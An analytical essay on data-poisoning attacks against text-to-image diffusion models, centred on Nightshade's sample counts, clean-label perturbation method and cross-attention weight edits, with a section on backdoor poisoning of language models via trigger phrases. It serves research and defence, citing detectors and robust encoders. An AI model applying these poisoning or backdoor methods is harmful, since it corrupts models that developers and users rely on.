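All these studies vary the number of correct images. They show that a model learns rare concepts less well, but not that wrong images can easily displace what it has learned. A very rare concept may not be worth attacking, because the model already draws it badly.

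Shan and colleagues ran two tests of whether concepts with fewer training images are easier to poison. In the first, they attacked 15 objects that differed in frequency and had more success with the rarer ones. Semantic frequency predicted the outcome better than word frequency, so images of related things seem to protect a word. In the second, they added correct images of the target concept and related concepts to the training data of their small model. The number of poison samples needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of related correct images, averaging about 2% of it. The second test is better evidence because it changed the number of images for a concept directly instead of comparing different concepts.

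The 2% rule doesn't hold for finished models, though. With 986,000 related images per concept, it would require nearly 20,000 poison samples, but about a hundred were enough. This is probably because the update didn't include those 986,000 images. It had only 100,000 ordinary pairs, and if "dog" was as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of them mentioned a dog. At the average semantic frequency of the target concepts, about 160 pairs would be related to each one. The update therefore had about as many poison samples as correct images for the concept. Earlier images could counteract the poison only through what the weights had retained from them.

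This is a rough estimate, because the update came from a different part of LAION and SDXL's original training data is not public. But Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four web datasets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and selection. For a developer who updates a finished model, then, the number of correct images in the new batch may matter more than the size of the original training set.

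The counts have errors in both directions. Many pictures show a concept that their caption doesn't name. Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION images, and the ten most popular celebrities on their list turned up 120 times. The captions named them in six of those cases. Abraham Lincoln accounted for 52 of the matches, and one caption named him. Verma and colleagues consider the omission harmless because the missed pictures of any one person make up at most 0.051% of all images. But the captions missed 95% of the pictures of these ten people, unless many of the matches were mistaken.

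They acknowledge that captions don't reveal how many images show everyday things such as shoes and trees. But images whose captions omit the object probably do little to protect the word from poisoning. A dog that the caption doesn't mention helps the network learn fur and paws, but it doesn't train the connection between those features and the word "dog", which is what a poison sample attacks.

Word counts can also overstate how many images show a concept. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 14% of the pairs in a smaller LAION-Aesthetics set, the image and caption had no concept in common. Captions that contain an ambiguous word, such as "watch" or "bear", also don't all refer to the same thing, so each meaning has fewer images than the word count.

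Other spellings and names have the opposite effect. The actress Thandiwe Newton has only 172 images under that name, about half the threshold for celebrities, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 draws her recognisably. Another 12,177 images carry the earlier spelling "Thandie", and the text encoder produces nearly the same vector for both names (cosine similarity 0.96). Counting only the current spelling would badly underestimate how much the model has learned about her.

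Recaptioning, which replaces the web captions with ones written by a vision-language model, would change all these figures. The model would probably mention the dog in many pictures whose original captions did not, which would raise the count for "dog". It might also write "a woman" where the web caption gave a name, which would lower the count for that name. The LAION frequencies apply to models trained on the web captions, so a developer who rewrites those captions would need to count again.

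## Poisoning a single word

An attacker who poisons a training set controls much less than someone who fine-tunes a model. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data. The attacker may use any images and captions, and may prepare them with the help of an open image model, but has no access to the training run or the finished model. According to Shan and colleagues, all earlier work on poisoning diffusion models assumed privileged access to the training process.

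The attacker wants the model to draw a destination concept, A (say "cat"), when a prompt asks for one target concept, C (say "dog"), while most other prompts work as before. The accepted view had been that this would take millions of poison samples because the training sets are so large.

### Cat pictures with dog captions

Shan and colleagues first tried the simplest kind of poison, known as dirty-label poison. They paired captions that mention the target concept with ordinary pictures of the destination concept, so a photograph of a cat might have the caption "a dog running on the beach". Anyone who looks at the pair can see that the caption is wrong.

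They attacked 121 concepts one at a time, 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. One of the four models was the small one that they trained from scratch on a million pairs. The other three were finished open models from Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd), which they trained further on 100,000 ordinary pairs plus the poison. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of images that no longer count as the target concept.

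| Dirty-label samples | Small model, trained from scratch | Finished models, updated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77% by CLIP, 82% by human raters | – |
| 750 | – | about 85% |
| 1,000 | 92% by CLIP, 98% by human raters | over 90% |

The 500 poison samples made up one in 2,000 of the small model's training pairs. The average target concept had 2,260 related correct images, more than four times the number of poison samples, but the model still usually failed to draw the concept.

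The finished models were only slightly harder to change. They had already learned each concept from more than 400 times as many related images, but 500 to 1,000 poison samples were still enough for a high success rate.

Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues think this is because a style such as cubism shows in the whole picture, whereas an object occupies only part of it. In a poisoned picture for "cat", for example, a beach in the background is still correct.

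A developer can counter this attack by checking whether captions fit their images and discarding the pairs that don't. The attack also needs hundreds of samples per word. Nightshade, the attack the paper is named after, addresses both problems.

### Making the samples pull in the same direction

Every training image pushes the network's weights in some direction. If 100 poison samples push equally hard in the same direction, their combined effect is 100 times that of one sample. If they push equally hard in unrelated directions, most of the effect cancels out and the total is only about √100, or 10, times as large. Real samples fall somewhere in between, so an attacker can get a larger effect from the same number of samples by choosing ones that push in more similar directions.

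Captions are one source of disagreement among poisoned samples. If a picture of a cat is captioned "A dog chasing a red ball past an old lighthouse", the model learns to associate the cat with the ball and the lighthouse as well as the dog, and the next caption will mention other things. Nightshade therefore selects captions that are mostly about the target concept, keeping those whose text-encoder vectors are close to the concept's vector.

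The images can also be inconsistent. Photographs of cats from the web show kittens, tabbies, cats asleep under a blanket and cats half hidden behind a sofa, so they don't all reinforce the same association. Nightshade instead uses prototypical cats, which an image model generates from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". These tend to look like that model's typical cat, so almost every sample reinforces the same association between "dog" and a typical cat.

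A person would still spot the wrong captions, so Nightshade's last step uses real pictures of dogs with correct captions. It changes each picture's pixels slightly, until the encoder's representation of the picture resembles that of one of the prototypical cats. With this "clean-label" poison, people see a correctly captioned dog, while the network trains on something close to a cat.

In a formula, with x for the dog picture, x_A for the prototypical cat and δ for the change to the pixels, the attack looks for

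δ\* = arg min_δ D( F(x + δ), F(x_A) ), where the visible size of δ is at most p

F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into features. In Stable Diffusion, this is the encoder that produces the latent. D is the distance between two sets of features, and p limits how different the altered picture may look to a person. A larger p brings the features closer to the cat's but makes the change easier to see.

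Shan and colleagues describe the altered pictures as visually identical to the originals, but a detector called LightShed identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge.

Nightshade needs fewer samples than the dirty-label attack, presumably because of how it chooses captions and prototypes. The pixel changes hide the poison but probably don't reduce the number of samples needed. At best, they make a dog picture count as the cat picture it imitates, so the altered dog should be no more potent than an openly mislabelled picture of the same cat.

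### How well it worked

The success rate was 70–80% with 50 Nightshade samples and above 84% with 200, compared with up to 8% without poison. The dirty-label attack needed about 750 samples, roughly four times as many, to reach a similar rate of 85% on the finished models.

These figures come from short prompts that name little besides the concept. Shan and colleagues also tried longer prompts that placed the concept in new surroundings, showed it from behind, changed its colour or asked for it in the style of a particular painter. The attack still succeeded around 90% of the time, about as often as with the short prompts. This makes sense if the poison has changed how the network processes the word itself. In "a blue dog in the rainforest", the vector for "dog" passes through the same altered weights as it does in "a dog". The change also spreads to related words such as "puppy", which is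 known as bleed-through, so using a different word does not always avoid the effect.

An attacker usually won't know which model a developer is going to train, so Shan and colleagues prepared the poison with one model and used it to attack another. The success rate fell but stayed at 72% or more for every combination. This isn't very surprising for Stable Diffusion models, because their encoders do the same job and have a similar design, so a change that works against one will often work against another.

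The attack also succeeds against DeepFloyd, but the explanation for Stable Diffusion doesn't obviously apply there. DeepFloyd generates small images directly as pixels, with no autoencoder, and enlarges them afterwards. A dog picture whose latent resembles a cat's still has the pixels of a dog, and shrinking it for training should remove some of the fine changes.

### Losing the dog or getting a cat

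All these success rates depend on a fairly weak test, because an attack counts as successful whenever CLIP labels the picture as anything other than the target concept. In the dog-to-cat attack, a picture of a cat counts as a success, but so does a horse or a brown smear that CLIP labels as a bear.

The paper's original abstract says Nightshade can "completely control the output of a prompt" in SDXL with fewer than 100 samples, but the success rate doesn't measure control. Showing control would require reporting how often the model draws the destination concept. With a success rate of 80%, the share of images that show cats could still be much lower. The example pictures suggest that disruption comes before control, since the poisoned SDXL draws malformed dogs at 50 samples and convincing cats only after a few hundred. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model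 draws cats.

In another respect, the test understates the damage, because CLIP also classifies badly deformed dogs as dogs. Shan and colleagues asked people to judge the pictures that passed the test, and they found only 40% usable at 25 poison samples and 20% at 50. Since 20–30% of the pictures pass at 50 samples, only about 4–6% of all the pictures are usable dogs (calculated from these two results, not reported in the paper).

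The evidence that 50 to 200 samples can ruin a word is much better than the evidence that they can redirect it to a chosen subject. Ruining the word is enough for an artist who wants to make it costly to train on pictures without permission, but someone who wants a model to draw a particular company's product has to redirect it.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which studied that second aim, used far more poison. It trained SDXL on images with a chosen logo worked into them and counted a success only if the logo appeared in the output. The poison made up between 25% and 100% of the training images. The comparison is loose, since reproducing a specific logo in otherwise normal pictures is a different task from turning dogs into cats, and less poison might also have worked. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that 100 samples are enough to put a chosen image into a model.

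### What a hundred samples amounts to

When a finished model is updated, a hundred poison samples are roughly as numerous as the correct images of the target concept. The average target concept had 986,000 related images among roughly 600 million, or 0.16%, so an update of 100,000 random pairs would contain about 164 of them. An appendix to the Nightshade paper gives the update size as 50,000 pairs, which would mean about 82. The table uses both figures to calculate what share of the material about a concept was poison. Only the success rates come from Shan and colleagues.

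| Poison samples | Success rate | Poison as a share of related images, if the update had 100,000 pairs | The same, if it had 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, Nightshade | 70–80% | 23% | 38% |
| 200, Nightshade | over 84% | 55% | 71% |
| 750, dirty-label | about 85% | 82% | 90% |
| 1,000, dirty-label | over 90% | 86% | 92% |

The dirty-label result on finished models is therefore unsurprising, because a model learns to draw cats if more than four out of five new pictures that come with the word "dog" show a cat. Nightshade is more impressive because 50 samples make the model draw the wrong thing for a word most of the time, even though correct images outnumber the poisoned ones by three to one (or by about 1.6 to one in the smaller update).

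These are averages, and a few very common concepts probably raise them, so a typical concept would have fewer correct images and a larger share of poison. Even with twice as many correct images, 200 Nightshade samples would still make up over a third of the material about the concept.

Real updates are much bigger than the one in the experiment. The update that produced Stable Diffusion 1.2 used more than a billion pairs, counting repeats, or about 10,000 times as many. At that scale, 100 samples would still be enough only if the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data.

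In Shan and colleagues' small model, a 90% success rate required poisoned samples equal to about 2% of the correct images related to the concept. For the average concept in that model, this is about 45 samples. In the main results, 50 samples gave only 70–80% success, so the ratio is approximate. If the ratio held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs, poisoning the average concept would require nearly 20,000 samples. Testing this would mean paying for a full training run.

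Twenty thousand images for one word is still only one in 30,000 of the images in the training set. But an attacker would have to get them all published and collected, with captions about the same thing, which is a much bigger task than posting a hundred.

The 2% ratio also allows a rough estimate of how much a finished model's earlier training protects it. About 200 poison samples came close to a 90% success rate against such a model. At 2%, that many would be needed against 10,000 correct images, but the update contained only about 164. If the 986,000 pretraining images supplied the rest of the resistance, each counted for about a hundredth of an image in the update. The estimate assumes a great deal, above all that the ratio works the same way in both kinds of training. It does fit the pattern in the results, in which earlier training makes a model harder to poison, but nowhere near in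 proportion to the number of pretraining images.

### A test by another group

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), at Korea University, Microsoft and KAIST, tested Nightshade independently in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They fine-tuned an already trained diffusion model on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic and varied the amount of poison. With Stable Diffusion's standard encoder, they found the model easy to attack even at low poisoning ratios. In their example, a prompt for a cake produced a car.

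This confirms that the attack works outside the laboratory that invented it, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. In one set of runs, Lee and colleagues used 100 poison samples. By the earlier calculation, a random set of 10,000 images would contain about 16 related to an average concept, so the poison would make up around 86% of the images related to that concept. That share is well above the one in the original Nightshade experiments and closer to that of the 1,000-sample dirty-label attack.

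They also used a different test of success, which an attack passed when the CLIP similarity between the picture and its prompt fell below 0.25. Like the original test, it detects that the picture no longer fits the word but doesn't require the picture to show the destination concept.

Their most useful result came from retraining the encoder so that small pixel changes no longer moved an image's latent very far, and then repeating the attack. The poison now had little effect, even when they allowed pixel changes large enough to be clearly visible. Because they had altered the encoder, this is good evidence that, in Stable Diffusion at least, Nightshade works by making the encoder produce the wrong latent for the picture. When the encoder gives a picture of a dog the right latent, the poison sample is just another correctly captioned training image.

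### A fixed number or a fixed share

The 2% ratio implies that a larger training set protects a word, as long as it contains more correct images of what the word names. Experiments on language models seem to show the opposite. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

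To plant a backdoor, they used poisoned documents that each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

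The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack did not need a fixed share.

Fine-tuning gave nearly the same answer. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever it saw a trigger. They mixed the poison into 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, and in all three cases the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poison samples. The formula they fitted to these results is

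success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison samples. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The dataset size has very little influence. According to the formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poison samples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, and a curve fitted over this range says little about datasets of a billion. In the pretraining experiments where they fitted such a curve, they found no dependence on dataset size at all.

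The closest evidence from models that train on images and captions comes from *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisoned CLIP's pretraining by altering captions. Success rose steeply once there were enough poison samples and then levelled off. Reaching that plateau took 35 samples when the goal was to tie one particular image to the wrong text. The paper considers this consistent with the idea that the quantity of poison decides the outcome. But the attack needed more samples on the second of the paper's two datasets, which it attributes to noisier captions.

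The results for "dog" and for trigger phrases may be compatible. A trigger is an arbitrary string, so a model learns almost nothing about it from ordinary text. Souly and colleagues could therefore add billions of words of clean text without contradicting the poison. But every large batch of ordinary image-caption pairs contains some correctly captioned dogs. If poison competes only with training data about the same word, the amount needed would stay roughly constant for a trigger, which has no such data, and would grow with the number of correct images for "dog". Both would still require a minimum number of poisoned examples for the model to learn the new association.

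Neither study tests this explanation directly. A direct test would vary the number of correct examples of the attacked word while keeping the size of the training set constant, and separately vary the size while keeping the number of those examples constant. Shan and colleagues did the first on their small model. Souly and colleagues did something like the second, but for triggers that had no correct examples to begin with.

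An experiment that Souly and colleagues cite falls somewhere between the two. Wan and colleagues (2023) gave T5, a language model from Google, about 100 poisoned examples during instruction training and made it treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. Some of those phrases would already have had a meaning for the model, which the poison had to overcome, so they are a better parallel to "dog" than a nonsense trigger is. But the model had already been pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show how much poison an attack during pretraining would require.

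For damage to a model's general quality, the share does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which they had corrupted a fraction ε, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Perplexity, the usual measure of such errors, rose by a relative amount Δ that roughly followed

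Δ ≈ k · εᵃ

where k and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that in a simple, smooth case a would equal 2, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. But in every case the damage depends on the fraction of bad data. For someone who wants to spoil a model in general, a bigger training set is a real obstacle. It offers much less protection against an attacker who wants to teach the model one new association.

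Even for triggers, the number of samples needed depends on how the model is trained. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In another experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of successive steps that include some poison. Both effects could plausibly apply to image models, since these also learn in small steps from batches of examples. The figure of 100 samples in the Nightshade results is therefore specific to the training setup as well as the word.

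Later training on clean data can also undo some of the harm. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned language model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. In a fine-tuning experiment with the poison concentrated at the start, 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the backdoor. A poisoned "dog" would probably recover faster, because clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, while almost any new batch of web images will include correctly captioned dogs. A rare word would recover more slowly, since fewer new images would have it in their captions.

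## Where in the network a concept is changed

Training on poisoned data can change every weight in the U-Net (860 million in Stable Diffusion 1), but changing what the model draws for one word requires changing far fewer. Most of the evidence points to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, W_K and W_V. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, these are the only U-Net weights that act directly on the words of the prompt.

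### Which weights move in fine-tuning

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, fine-tuned all layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net on images of a new concept. They then measured how far the weights of each layer l had moved relative to their original size:

Δ_l = ‖θ′_l − θ_l‖ / ‖θ_l‖

Here θ_l is the layer's weights before fine-tuning and θ′_l is those after. The cross-attention layers hold only 5% of the model's weights. For one concept, the moongate (a circular gateway), they changed much more on average than the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, or the rest of the network. Other concepts gave similar results.

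Their second experiment is better evidence, because weights can change a lot without changing the picture much. They trained only W_K and W_V, plus a word vector for the identifier where the concept needed one. They call this method Custom Diffusion and compared it with training the whole U-Net in the same way.

| Method | Weights trained | Fit to prompt (CLIP) | Likeness (CLIP) | KID × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
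| Custom Diffusion | W_K, W_V and a word vector | 0.795 | 0.775 | 20.96 |
| The same, with the whole U-Net | U-Net and a word vector | 0.795 | 0.748 | 19.27 |
| DreamBooth | U-Net | 0.781 | 0.776 | 32.53 |
| Textual Inversion | a word vector | 0.670 | 0.827 | 22.27 |

KID, like FID, measures the distance between generated and real images, and lower is better. The real images here showed things similar to the new concept, so a high value suggests that the model has overfitted or lost its ability to draw typical examples of them.

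Training only the two matrices, as Custom Diffusion does, worked about as well as training everything. People comparing images from the two versions chose Custom Diffusion's 55% of the time for fit to the prompt and 54% for likeness. Custom Diffusion stores 75 MB per concept, whereas DreamBooth stores 3 GB.

These scores concern adding a concept, but a side effect of the training is more informative about poisoning. When Kumari and colleagues trained the key and value matrices on moongates without any ordinary images, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced pictures that looked like moongates. Changing only these matrices was enough to displace the meaning of an everyday word that the model already knew. Mixing in 200 real images with similar captions largely prevented this.

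Changes to W_V seem to matter more than changes to W_K. *Textual Localization* (2024) fine-tuned the cross-attention layers on six concepts and found that the value weights changed most. This fits the role of the values, which determine what a word adds to the picture. *ConceptSplit* (2025) found that training the keys, alone or together with the values, made the attention maps noisy, so its method trains only the values. But in *Textual Localization*'s tests, training both matrices gave the best or second-best result on most measures, so the keys probably contribute too.

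### Causal tracing

An experiment by Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, seems at first to contradict all this. They used causal tracing, a method that researchers had earlier applied to language models. It compares three runs of Stable Diffusion on the same caption:

1. The clean run draws the picture normally.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the word vector of the subject, for example "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer fits the caption.
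3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at every drawing step it copies the output of a single layer from the clean run.

Basu and colleagues call the layer causal if the restored picture fits the caption again, as judged by CLIP similarity. They tested the U-Net's 70 layers one at a time and found causal layers scattered through the network, which differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, actions or colours. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered for actions only. In general, though, the cross-attention layers were not causal, and much of the information appeared to be in the self-attention layers and the residual blocks, which process the image without using the text.

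The design of the test probably explains most of the disagreement. The noise enters with the text, and all 16 cross-attention layers receive it, so restoring one leaves the other 15 still receiving the corrupted word. A restored self-attention layer or residual block passes on part of the picture from the clean run, including what cross-attention had already added. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole prompt, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture, so those layers could evidently supply its content without any usable text.

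Causal tracing shows that the U-Net handles visual content in many places, but it provides little evidence about which weights connect that content to a word. The model can already draw cats, so only that connection has to change for "dog" to produce cats.

Basu and colleagues found a single causal location in the text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Editing one matrix there took under a second and could remove styles and objects or update facts. After one such edit, the CLIP similarity between pictures for "President of the US" and a caption naming Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29, while the similarity for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Editing the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks did not produce the intended changes. Poisoned images normally can't change the first layer because developers keep the text encoder frozen, but someone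 who edits a model's files directly can.

### Attention maps of poisoned models

If poison changes the connection between word and image, the change should show in the cross-attention maps. Shan and colleagues compared the maps of Stable Diffusion 2 before and after an update with 200 Nightshade samples. The map for "hat" showed the outline of a hat before the update and a banana, the destination concept, afterward. For "handbag", the outline changed to a fork.

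Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 three times on 20,000 images, once without poison, once with 200 samples that turned "fish" into a bicycle, and once with 200 that turned "bird" into a chandelier. All three models then drew "a photo of bird" from the same starting noise. The map for "bird" showed a chandelier only in the model trained on the "bird" poison. In the control trained on the "fish" poison, the map still looked like a bird, so training on poison in general doesn't explain the chandelier outline.

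These maps confirm that the poisoned word is now associated with a different object, but they are weaker evidence about which weights changed. A map depends on the queries as well as the keys, and the queries come from the image being generated. Once that image contains a banana, the map for "hat" may well take on the banana's outline even if the keys have not changed.

### Solving for new weights

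A more direct test is to edit only the matrices that produce the keys and values, W_K and W_V, without any training images, and see whether the model draws something different for the word. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) did this in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with a method called TIME. The user supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so its vector for "roses" in the second prompt carries some information about "blue". TIME changes W_K and W_V so that "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as "roses" in the second.

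In Stable Diffusion 1.4 these matrices make up 2.2% of the weights, or about 19 million. The edit took 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card because it has an exact solution.

Take one matrix W, either W_K or W_V, and one word. Let c be the vector of the target concept, say "dog", and c\* that of the destination concept, "cat". The matrix currently turns c into Wc, and the desired output is v\* = Wc\*. The new matrix W′ should bring c close to v\* while staying close to W, so it minimises

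‖W′c − v\*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term measures how far the word is from its new output, and the second sums the squared changes to all entries of the matrix. The positive number λ sets the weight of the second term.

Write Δ for the change W′ − W and g for the gap v\* − Wc. The expression becomes ‖Δc − g‖² + λ‖Δ‖². At the minimum its derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

2(Δc − g)cᵀ + 2λΔ = 0, and therefore Δ = (g − Δc)cᵀ / λ

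The right-hand side is a column times the row cᵀ, so Δ must have the form u cᵀ for some column u. Putting this back in, with cᵀc = ‖c‖², gives λu = g − u‖c‖², or u = g / (λ + ‖c‖²). The result is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wc) cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

This is a rank-1 change, like the smallest possible LoRA, and for "dog" it adds the cat output minus the dog output. With several words or prompts, the formula contains sums over their vectors and a matrix inverse, but the principle is the same. Basu and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for their matrix in the text encoder.

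### How far other words move

The formula also gives the effect on every other word. For a word with vector x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + [ (c · x) / (λ + ‖c‖²) ] g

Every word's output therefore moves in the same direction g, by an amount that depends on how closely the word's vector x aligns with c. If all vectors have length 1, c · x is the cosine of the angle between c and x. The table gives the movement as a share of the gap between the dog and cat outputs.

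| Cosine between the word and the target | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target itself) | 91% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If "puppy" had a cosine of 0.8 to "dog", an edit that targets only "dog" would still move "puppy" by 73% of the gap. A word with a cosine of 0.1 would barely move. A larger λ shrinks both movements by the same factor, so it weakens the edit without making it more selective.

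Orgad and colleagues tested how selective edits are in practice. They wrote 147 pairs of prompts, such as "a dog" and "a green dog", each with five related prompts that should change too ("a puppy") and five that shouldn't ("a cat"). They kept the 104 pairs that the unedited model could draw properly. They then used CLIP to determine which of the two descriptions fitted each picture better.

| Share of pictures with the desired result | Before the edit | After the edit |
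|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts that should change | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Nearby prompts that should stay the same | 90.1% | 68.3% |

Rewriting 2.2% of the weights was enough to change a concept most of the time, but the change often spread to related concepts. FID, the measure of overall image quality, did not reflect this damage and improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

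Raising λ helped little, as the formula predicts. On a small validation set of eight pairs, raising it from 0.1 to 1,000 cut success on related prompts from 67.8% to 57.0%, while nearby prompts improved only from 65.4% to 68.0%. The effect of such a large λ was probably modest because the real vectors are much longer than 1. In the same test, editing only W_V gave 59.8% on related prompts and 69.4% on nearby ones, which again suggests that the values account for most of the change and the keys for some of it.

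Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, made the edit more selective by naming the words to protect. TIME's second term resists all changes to the matrix equally, so an edit that makes doctors female may do the same to teachers. Unified Concept Editing minimises

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

where the first sum covers the concepts to edit and the second the concepts to preserve. This too has an exact solution:

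W′ = ( Σ vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ Wcⱼcⱼᵀ ) ( Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ )⁻¹

If we add "puppy" to the preserved concepts in the example and keep TIME's second term with λ = 0.1, "dog" moves 81% of the way and "puppy" only 14%, down from 73%. Unlisted words get much less protection. If "wolf" had a cosine of 0.8 to "dog" and 0.6 to "puppy", it would still move 70%. Gandikota and colleagues used the method mainly to remove artists' styles and unsafe content and to reduce stereotypes.

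### From an edit to a poisoned image

An attacker who posts images online can't set a matrix to a calculated value, but training pushes it the same way. For the error ‖Wc − v\*‖², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

W′ = W + 2η (v\* − Wc) cᵀ

This is the same change as before, except that 2η replaces 1/(λ + ‖c‖²). One training step on the pair "dog" and cat moves the matrix in the same direction as the calculated edit, though usually by much less.

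Real training never specifies a v\*, because it only lowers the error in the predicted noise. But the chain rule gives the adjustment a similar form. For each image, the change to W_V is a sum with one term per token of the caption, and each term is a column times the row cᵀ of that token. The column is the change in the token's value that would lower the error. So an image captioned "dog" affects other words to the extent that their vectors align with those in its caption. (This is exact for plain gradient descent. The optimisers in common use rescale the step for each weight.)

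This also helps to explain why Nightshade selects captions close to "dog": their adjustments have nearly the same row cᵀ, so they add up.

Correct images pull the other way. Suppose p poison samples ask for the cat output and n correct images ask for the output the model already gives, all with the same vector c of length 1. Minimising the total error then moves the word by

p / (p + n + λ)

of the gap. For a small λ, this is almost exactly the poison's share of the related images, an estimated 23% with 50 Nightshade samples. Yet 70–80% of the pictures were wrong at that dose.

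### What the linear picture leaves out

Part of the difference may come from the captions of the correct images. They vary, so they constrain the exact vector for "dog" less than the calculation assumes. But the network also does several things that the formula leaves out.

The values affect the picture nonlinearly. Sixteen cross-attention layers act at each of tens of drawing steps, each on an image that earlier layers have already changed, and guidance amplifies the prompt's influence. A moderate shift early on could therefore change the picture from a dog to something else, and the attack can count as a success even if the output isn't fully a cat.

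Keys affect the image through the softmax function, which makes the tokens' weights sum to one at each position in the image. If the key for "dog" changes, the weights of all other words in the prompt change as well, even if their own keys and values stay the same. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore calculates its edits from the output of the cross-attention layers during drawing, which reflects both the text vector and how the network uses it.

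A word's vector c also depends on the rest of the prompt, and the tokens after "dog" carry information about the dog too. Partly for this reason, TIME edits all the tokens of the prompt, and Orgad and colleagues added variants such as "a photo of a dog" when calculating the edit. *AlignIT* (2024) found that existing methods for teaching a model a new subject also alter the keys and values of other words in the prompt.

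The rest of the network must already be able to turn the new output v\* into a picture. Orgad and colleagues found that TIME worked best for descriptions that the unedited model could already draw well (a correlation of 0.73). Turning dogs into cats meets this condition, but drawing a logo or person missing from the training data does not. Nightshade-style training can also change the rest of the U-Net, so the formula describes the easiest way to change a word but not necessarily everything that training changes.

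### Newer models without separate cross-attention

The location of a concept varies even among models with a U-Net. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing works less well on SDXL and DeepFloyd than on early versions of Stable Diffusion. It introduces another way to find the U-Net layers that control an attribute, then applies closed-form edits to them. For some styles, it could narrow the location to a small group of neurons.

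Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are diffusion transformers, which replace the U-Net with a stack of similar blocks. The words and image patches form one sequence, and in each block every item can attend to every other. The text therefore has its own queries, and its vectors change from block to block in response to the image.

According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), Unified Concept Editing works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections. Diffusion transformers compute keys and values from the text with linear matrices, but only the first block receives text that the image has not yet influenced. In later blocks, the vector for "dog" depends on the image and the noise level, so there is no fixed c to put into the formula. The argument about gradients still holds, because the adjustment to any linear matrix is a sum of columns times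 the matrix's input vectors. But those inputs vary from image to image, which makes it harder to predict how far a change will spread.

LoRAs trained on FLUX show that small corrections can teach such a model a new subject, but a LoRA often adapts matrices throughout the network, so we can't tell from its success which of them matter. A closer equivalent of Kumari and colleagues' experiment would be to train only the matrices that produce keys and values from the text, and compare the result with training the whole network. These matrices would be hard to isolate in FLUX, because its later blocks use the same matrices for words and image patches.

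## Spread to related words and collapse of the whole model

Poisoning "dog" also affects related words such as "puppy". Shan and colleagues measured this bleed-through in SDXL. They poisoned a concept with Nightshade samples, prompted the model for 2,000 concepts including the target, and grouped the results by the distance between each concept's vector and the target's. The percentages are attack success rates, measured with CLIP.

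| Distance from the target | Number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

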